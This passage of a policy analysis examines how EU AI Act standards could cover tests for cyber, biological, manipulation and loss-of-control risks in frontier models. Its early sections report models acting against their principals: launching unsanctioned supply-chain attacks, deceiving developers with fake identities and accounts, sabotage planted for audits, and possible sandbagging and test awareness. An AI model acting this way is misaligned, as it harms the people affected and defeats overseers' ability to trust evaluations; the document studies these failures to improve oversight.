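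A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse than it otherwise would. Similarly, a pilot who isn't reckless might attempt a landing in a flight simulator that she would never risk with passengers on board. This seemed at first to explain the incidents, since Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic largely accepted that explanation in July.

It later withdrew that judgement. When Anthropic showed single pieces of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been while working on its task. Edits that made the surroundings look more real didn't meaningfully change the model's actions until the evidence was unambiguous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the AISI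 incident. In its reconstructions, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A model that decides its situation is probably simulated can still do real harm, so the paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real.

This advice deals with models that misbehave in tests, but good behaviour in tests remains ambiguous. In Anthropic's simulations, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took the harmful actions about 30% of the time, far less often than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model, but disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of training or because they were more aware of being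 tested. A company's own safety report probably won't settle this question if two well-resourced teams with access to the models can't.

AISI now uses simulations for the riskiest of these tests. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), a language model simulated the entire outside world, so nothing the tested model did could reach a real person. GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers and, according to AISI, posted comments from fake accounts. It attacked in 29.2% of simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The German consultancy ctsd gives 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that Astra went beyond its task in a minority of cases even when the instructions spelled out what was allowed, so vague instructions can't be the whole explanation.

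OpenAI, however, reports that across its own alignment tests Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results can be true, because AISI tested one kind of situation and OpenAI combined several. But a standard based on a single overall propensity score would have ranked Astra as safer and hidden the type of behaviour that had just caused real incidents.

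### The case that the field is further along

Parts of the research on loss of control are no longer speculative, although it is often considered the most speculative of the four risks. Järviniemi and colleagues registered their analysis in advance and released their code and transcripts, so another laboratory can check nearly all of their work. Secrecy is less of an obstacle here than in biology, because publishing a scenario about a suppressed email doesn't help criminals.

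Loss-of-control tests can now also be compared with real cases. Anthropic has published the complete transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, and both Anthropic and AISI have reproduced the behaviour in simulations, whereas no biological evaluator has a record of a model-assisted attack. Reproducing a known failure is easier than predicting it, but a test that does so and distinguishes a model at 80% from one at 30% is measuring something about the models' tendencies.

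Researchers can also test an audit on models with planted failures. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic, then had a person and an automated auditor examine them alongside two harmless models. The audit caught all three saboteurs with no false positives. This is a good design, the closest in the field to testing an HIV kit on blood samples known to be positive. But with only three saboteurs, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% at 95% confidence, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. An audit that can find open sabotage may also miss the reckless problem-solving behind the 2026 incidents.

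Anthropic reports substantial progress on an older set of tests in which models had resorted to blackmail. This may be real improvement, but it may also mean that developers train against well-known scenarios, which would make those tests less informative as more people learn about them.

### How the tests measure up

| Criterion | Tests of ability | Tests of propensity |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed definition | Clear for single tasks, but no agreed list of abilities that add up to loss of control | Clear within a scenario, but the risk itself ranges from Deviation to extinction |
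| Internal validity | Good, provided the model is trying | Improving, though judges make mistakes and models may recognise the test |
| Reproducibility | Good, since computers can score most tasks | Good for published scenarios, but rates move with wording and length |
| Human reference point | Available for AI research, scarce for self-replication | Missing from the main studies, which don't show how often people would do the same |
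| Link from score to harm | Weak, since nobody knows which abilities would be enough | Weak, since tests before release missed the 2026 incidents |
| Lasting threshold | None agreed | None, since a count of zero can't establish safety and models may learn the tests |

The ability tests are similar to those for cyber offence, and a committee could use much the same clauses on tools, attempts and computing budgets. It would also need to add a check for models that deliberately underperform.

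For propensity, a standard could require providers to state how many different scenarios they used and to report the highest rate of harmful acts compatible with their results, instead of "none observed". People should read every case that an automated judge flags, plus a sample of those it passes. Providers should run each scenario with and without a goal conflict, and with and without explicit limits, and report how the rate changes. At least some tasks should have no permitted solution, because Anthropic's tests lacked such tasks. Evaluators should be able to read the model's full reasoning, and they should count a harmful act even if the model wrote that it was being tested.

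None of these clauses would justify a maximum acceptable rate. A provider could meet any limit by choosing scenarios with few incentives to misbehave, so the standard should also require providers to add a new scenario after each serious incident, including incidents at other companies.

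## Whether a standard can cover some risks and leave the rest to guidance

A committee could write useful clauses for all four risks today, but they would settle much more for some risks than for others. A partial standard is therefore appealing. It would give providers a presumption of conformity for cyber and perhaps biological testing, while they followed the Code for manipulation and loss of control. The AI Act probably allows this, but a few words in Article 55(2) could make it counterproductive.

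### How far a presumption reaches

Article 40(1), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, gives a presumption of conformity to models that conform with harmonised standards "or parts thereof", to the extent that those standards cover the obligation. The Act therefore allows for incomplete standards and for providers that follow only part of a standard.

If CEN and CENELEC publish a standard on testing models for cyber offence, the Commission cites it, and a provider follows all of it, the AI Office must presume that the provider's cyber tests meet that part of its duty to evaluate the model. The presumption doesn't cover the provider's biological tests. It also doesn't cover everything the provider does about cyber offence, because Article 55(1) deals with mitigating risks, reporting incidents and securing the model in separate points. If a provider tested its model well but released it with useless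 safeguards, the presumption wouldn't protect the release.

### What "until a harmonised standard is published" could mean

Article 55(2) lets providers rely on codes of practice "until a harmonised standard is published". It doesn't state what that standard has to cover, so lawyers could read it in at least three ways.

On a literal reading of the AI Act, a standard covering only cyber risk would stop providers from relying on the Code for any of the four risks. For the other three, they would have to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. They could probably submit the same tests and reports as before, but the Code would no longer be a recognised way to comply. A partial standard would then reduce legal certainty for the risks it left out.

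In October, CEN and CENELEC published a quality management standard for high-risk AI systems. Once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, a harmonised standard will exist, and on the literal reading nobody could rely on the Code any longer. Legislators can't have meant that, so there must be some link between the standard and the obligation for the standard to displace the Code. The dispute is about how close that link has to be.

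**One reading is that reliance on the Code ends only where the standard applies.** Providers would then use the cyber standard for cyber offence and the Code for everything else, as supporters of a split want. The next sentence of Article 55(2) supports this reading, because it limits the presumption to what a standard covers. So does recital 117 of the EU AI Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, which refers to a standard that the AI Office has "assessed as suitable to cover the relevant obligations". Article 56 also directs the AI Office to encourage the adaptation of codes "in light of emerging standards", which would make little sense if the first standard displaced the whole code.

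**Providers can rely on the Code until standards cover everything in Article 55(1).** They could therefore keep using it after a partial standard was published, even for a risk the standard covered, such as cyber offence. This would give them less reason to adopt the standard.

The middle reading fits the text best. Its weakness is that the Act doesn't mention the four risks. Article 55(1) sets out four duties, and the division by risk comes from the Code. Someone could therefore argue that a cyber standard covers the duty to evaluate, though incompletely, and so ends reliance on the Code for all evaluations.

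The Commission has already accepted that a company can rely on only part of the code of practice. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and has to show by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. But the code's chapters correspond to separate obligations in the Act, whereas a standard for only some risks would cover just part of a single obligation.

No standard for general-purpose models exists, so no court has had to choose between these readings. The Commission could remove most of the doubt by stating, before it cites a partial standard, that the Code remains available for the risks that standard leaves out. Providers would then know how the AI Office will act, but only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Article 55(2) also still refers to an "approved" code, although the European Parliament and Council replaced approval with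 an assessment of adequacy in July.

### The instruments and their effects

If a standard covered only some risks, the Commission and the standards bodies could still provide detailed text on the others through several instruments.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Effect for a provider that follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | Presumption of conformity for what it covers |
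| Common specification | The Commission, through an implementing act | Presumption of conformity for what it covers |
| Technical specification | Standards bodies | No presumption, but some evidence of good practice |
| Technical report | Standards bodies | No presumption; it informs and sets no requirements |
| Updated Code | Independent experts in the first version, with the Commission assessing adequacy | A recognised way to show compliance, without a presumption |
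| Commission guidelines | The Commission | Shows how the Commission reads the Act, but doesn't bind courts |

A technical specification may suit manipulation and loss of control best. Pouget and Zuhdi describe it as a precursor to a full standard, for use when significant uncertainty remains. Their example is a planned international specification on using AI in safety functions. A committee could describe a persuasion trial in as much detail as a standard would, see how providers use the description, and later turn the specification into a standard. Until then, the AI Office could ask a provider why it had departed from the specification.

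The Commission cannot yet write common specifications for general-purpose models. Article 41 requires it to request a harmonised standard first, and allows common specifications only if that request fails, for instance because the standards bodies refuse it, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. The Commission has made no such request for general-purpose models. The European Ombudsman has asked the Commission whether it would replace deficient AI standards with common specifications of its own.

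This condition affects how the Commission should word a future request. If it requests standards on all four risks and receives only two, it can probably write common specifications for the others. Article 41 gives it no such power over risks it left out of a request that was fulfilled. The Commission could therefore keep more options open by requesting standards on all four with different deadlines, even if it expects only some of them soon.

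As a further backstop, Article 56(9) allows the Commission to adopt common rules for the obligations in Article 55 if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. The Omnibus left this power in place. But the AI Office would first have to reject the Code it now accepts, so this is a poor way to fix a gap in the coverage of one risk.

### What Measure 4.1 demands

Providers must still measure a risk that a standard leaves to the Code. Measure 4.1, as Zacherl reproduces it, requires them to set measurable, capability-based tiers for all four specified risks. They may add propensities, risk estimates or other metrics.

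The provider must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why this method works. It describes the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached. A provider that had reached its second tier for cyber offence might, for example, forecast a 50% chance of reaching the third within eight months. Before release, the provider compares the model with the tiers and adds a safety margin for errors in testing, later improvements to the model and safeguards that people might get round. If the risk isn't acceptable, the provider must not go ahead with the release.

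Splitting the risks between a standard and guidance would leave manipulation and loss of control out of the standard because they were judged too hard to measure, but the Code would still require measurable tiers for both.

### How precisely frameworks define the tiers

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers who want to follow the Code. METR doesn't recommend its tiers as sufficient, but they show how far an experienced evaluator got with each risk. The version of November 2025 has these:

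| Risk | Tier | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Damaging attacks at or below the cost of human experts; a higher tier covers campaigns lasting several days | The model solves half of the tasks that take an expert 8 hours, or 40 hours for the higher tier |
| CBRN | Guidance that significantly helps non-experts towards a chemical or biological weapon able to kill more than 100 people | Its scores on biological tests are similar to those of three named models from 2025 |
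| Loss of control, through AI research | Progress that could outpace oversight | The model completes half of the machine learning projects that take experts at least 40 hours, or more than doubles researchers' speed |
| Loss of control, through sabotage | Ability to sabotage an AI company's critical safety work | It has an 80% time horizon above 8 hours on software tasks, or shows one of five other warning signs |
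| Harmful manipulation | Left blank | Left blank |

The cyber tiers don't specify a computing budget, although they look the most exact. AISI found that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the 80% horizon of frontier models from about 2 hours to about 14. If success falls with task length as in the earlier worked example, the 50% horizon is four times the 80% horizon, so it would rise from about 8 hours to about 56. The same models would only just reach METR's lower tier with 2.5 million tokens but would be well past the higher tier with 50 million.

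The CBRN tier is partly circular. METR chose the three models because their developers had taken precautions in case the models were dangerous, so a new model reaches the tier by resembling models whose danger was uncertain. METR allows later evidence, such as a laboratory trial, to overturn this. Active Site ran such a trial, but it was too small to be conclusive. The tier also leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, which the Code includes.

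The tiers for loss of control are more precise than people often assume, but they measure a model's ability and give little indication of whether the model would use it. They also change quickly. In August 2025, METR's tier for AI research was set at projects of 8 hours, and three months later METR raised it to 40 hours. A provider can make such a change in an afternoon, but a standards committee would need a new round of comments and votes.

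For manipulation, METR quotes the Code's definition and notes that someone should define a measurable tier, then lists safeguards without defining one. Its August version suggested ten tests or other measures for loss of control, four for CBRN, and two each for cyber offence and manipulation. METR specialises in autonomous models, so the missing tier may partly reflect what its staff know best, but it also shows that the Code's requirement isn't enough to get a measurable tier defined.

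Companies' own frameworks are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe". For loss of control, companies mostly described open research questions instead of the safeguards needed to meet the criteria.

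These scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and several frameworks have changed since they were scored. But vague thresholds are common across risks, so a standard that left manipulation and loss of control to guidance would still lack precise thresholds for biological and cyber risks.

### One quality clause for all four risks

Pouget and Zuhdi's condition that an inspector must be able to verify a requirement objectively is easier to judge with an actual clause. A committee might start with this one:

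> The provider shall fix the sample size before testing and justify it with a power calculation. It shall report the result with a 95% confidence interval and a named human reference point, and shall list the known differences between the test and real conditions.

An inspector could check nearly all of this from documents. It still runs into a different problem for each risk.

A standard comes closest to working for cyber offence. The provider names its tasks, a computer scores them, and the provider lists how the test differs from a real attack, including that nobody was defending the network. But the provider could choose tasks that every recent model solves and report the result with a narrow confidence interval.

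In *biology*, the problem is the power calculation, which depends on how large an effect the provider wants to detect. A provider could plan for a very large effect, as Active Site did, and comply with a trial too small to detect a modest uplift that would still matter. The clause therefore needs to specify the smallest uplift worth detecting, and choosing that threshold is a decision about acceptable risk.

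Manipulation tests can easily meet the statistical requirements, since providers can recruit thousands of people and compare the model with professional canvassers. But the clause doesn't mention distortion, so a provider could comply by measuring how well its model persuades people with accurate facts.

For *loss of control*, the clause doesn't define what counts as one observation, so a provider could count repeats of one scenario as independent trials. The provider would also struggle to supply the human reference point, which the main studies lack.

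A committee could fix the clause with a short annex for each risk. For cyber offence, the annex would rule out tasks that leading models nearly always solve. For manipulation, it would require a count of false claims and a later follow-up. For loss of control, it would count scenarios separately from repeats and make the human comparison optional. Technical experts could agree on these three. For this clause, the biological annex would be harder to finish than the manipulation annex, the reverse of the usual order, because it would have to state how much uplift matters, and experts can't determine that from test data alone.

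### A clause with a threshold

The same committee might then add a second clause:

> A model reaches the tier when its score is above the limit.

The clause needs a rule for uncertain results before anyone chooses a limit. In Active Site's trial, the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If the limit were 1.5, the models in the trial would reach the tier under a rule that includes a model unless its whole interval is below the limit, but not under a rule that requires the whole interval to be above it. Requiring proof that a model is above the limit rewards providers for running small trials, but there may be too few volunteers available to prove that a model is below it. The Code's safety margin favours caution but doesn't specify how much.

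Filling in the limit creates further difficulties:

- **Cyber offence, a horizon of 40 hours.** The result depends on the token limit, and AISI's suite has few long tasks.
- **Biology, the average expert's score on a virology test.** Recent models already far exceed it.
- **Manipulation, a shift of 5 points.** The same chatbot could pass a covert test and fail an open one.
- **Loss of control, one harmful act in 1,000 trials.** Ruling out a higher rate takes about 3,000 independent trials without a harmful act, and the provider chooses the scenarios.

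More technical work could mostly repair the cyber threshold, by setting a fixed budget and building longer tasks. The other thresholds also require someone to decide which harms count and how much of them to tolerate. Standard setters are reluctant to make these decisions. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the Commission, working with civil society, could make them for fundamental rights. In their example, a consistent 20% gap between a hiring system's scores for different groups would lead to further investigation.

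That kind of threshold is easier to defend than a pass mark, because crossing it leads to more testing and doesn't classify the model as dangerous. If the committee sets the threshold too low, a provider wastes some time and money. If the committee sets it too high, the provider may miss a danger, but a result below the threshold should not give the provider a presumption that the model is safe.

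### Where the effort would go

Providers have limited money and staff for testing, so standardising some risks would probably change how much work they do on the others. Supporters of a split can plausibly argue that this work would increase, and opponents that it would not. If a company's cyber team takes four months to design tests for each model and two months to run them, a standard that supplied the tests would free most of the four months for work on other risks. But if the standard gave credit for ever larger computing budgets, the team might use that time for more cyber testing instead.

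Some evidence suggests that companies put more effort into risks they can define and measure. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it made measurability one criterion for tracking a risk, and it removed persuasion from the tracked categories. Stelling and colleagues found that companies focus on predefined categories such as CBRN and cyber offence, and that most score near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Neither finding proves that a partial standard would lead companies to neglect the risks left to guidance. OpenAI had other criteria and kept other controls on persuasion, and companies may focus on biological and cyber risks because they consider those the most dangerous.

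The evidence that a split would free effort for the remaining risks is weaker. According to the Code's recitals, providers can save work by sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, and a standard would make sharing easier. But providers need not put the effort they save into manipulation or loss of control. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the best practices found in the group would score 54%, three times the median. Companies have therefore not made many improvements that a competitor has already shown to be feasible, which suggests that a shortage of ready methods isn't their only obstacle.

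Staff are also harder to move than money, since someone who builds simulated networks can't necessarily run a persuasion trial. The AI Office may be better placed than the companies to benefit from a split. If a standard settled most arguments about cyber tests, the Office could spend more of its inspections on the risks still under the Code. The split would do less damage if the Office announced this in advance, because providers would then expect questions about the risks without a standard.

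### Dividing by type of requirement

A committee could also write a harmonised standard that covers all four risks but only sets out how to run and report an evaluation. Technical specifications would describe particular tests, and the Code would continue to govern risk tiers and release decisions. For example, a provider testing for manipulation would follow the standard on sample sizes and reporting, take a trial design from a specification, and justify its tiers under the Code.

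Splitting the duty to evaluate by aspect fits Article 55 better than splitting it by risk, because the standard would cover one aspect for every risk. It also avoids giving providers the impression that two of the four risks matter less. The companies' frameworks offer some support too. The combined best practice of the twelve companies scores 75% on governance, meaning who decides and who checks, and 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while some methods of analysis are still under development. Rules about who checks an evaluation and what they record will probably be ready for a standard before rules about how to interpret a score.

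The danger is that a standard could be precise but omit what matters most. Pouget and Zuhdi describe a standard from the engineering association IEEE that sets out five measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems but doesn't connect them to risk, so a developer can't tell which level is appropriate. The international standard for safety in electronic systems, by contrast, assigns one of four levels according to the danger of a failure, and a table lists what engineers must do at each. Nobody could fill in such a table for AI models with confidence yet, but a committee could fix its layout and require providers to fill it in and give their reasons.

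The standard would also have to state what it leaves out. Otherwise, a provider might run an irrelevant test correctly and claim the presumption for its whole evaluation. A sentence saying that the standard covers how providers conduct and report tests, but not which tests they choose, would prevent most such claims. The AI Office could still object that the provider had measured the wrong thing.

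### Monitoring models in use

Some of what tests can't measure becomes visible after release. At the July 2026 meeting of the signatories' taskforce, the AI Office presented analysis of models in use as a complement to pre-release tests, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

The Code already requires monitoring, for example through bug bounties, incident forms, searches of public forums and known malware, and logs that protect users' privacy. Providers must also give enough outside evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed. If a provider learns that real use undermines the external validity of its tests, it must update its report to the AI Office. Reports on its most capable models generally have to be updated every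 six months anyway, which would mean about six updates in the time CEN and CENELEC took to produce their first AI Act standard.

Monitoring would help most with manipulation and loss of control, because it shows how people use a model and can catch behaviour too rare to appear in laboratory tests. It would help less with biology, where misuse is rare and the most dangerous users have strong reasons to hide. It would help very little with open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

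A standard could cover the quality of monitoring without setting any limit on risk. It could require providers to plant known cases and report how many their monitors find. If a monitor finds 60% of the planted cases and 30 real ones, the best estimate of the total number of real cases is 50, provided the planted cases resemble the real ones. An inspector could check these tests for all four risks.

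The taskforce also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which CADE describes as covering cases where a provider might change its approach to safety because competitors are releasing potentially unsafe models. The AI Office stressed that providers should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Stelling and colleagues had already found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let them weaken their standards together. This risk is especially high for a tier that each provider writes for itself. If one company releases a model above its old limit, a second can cite that release to raise its own, even though neither model has become any safer.
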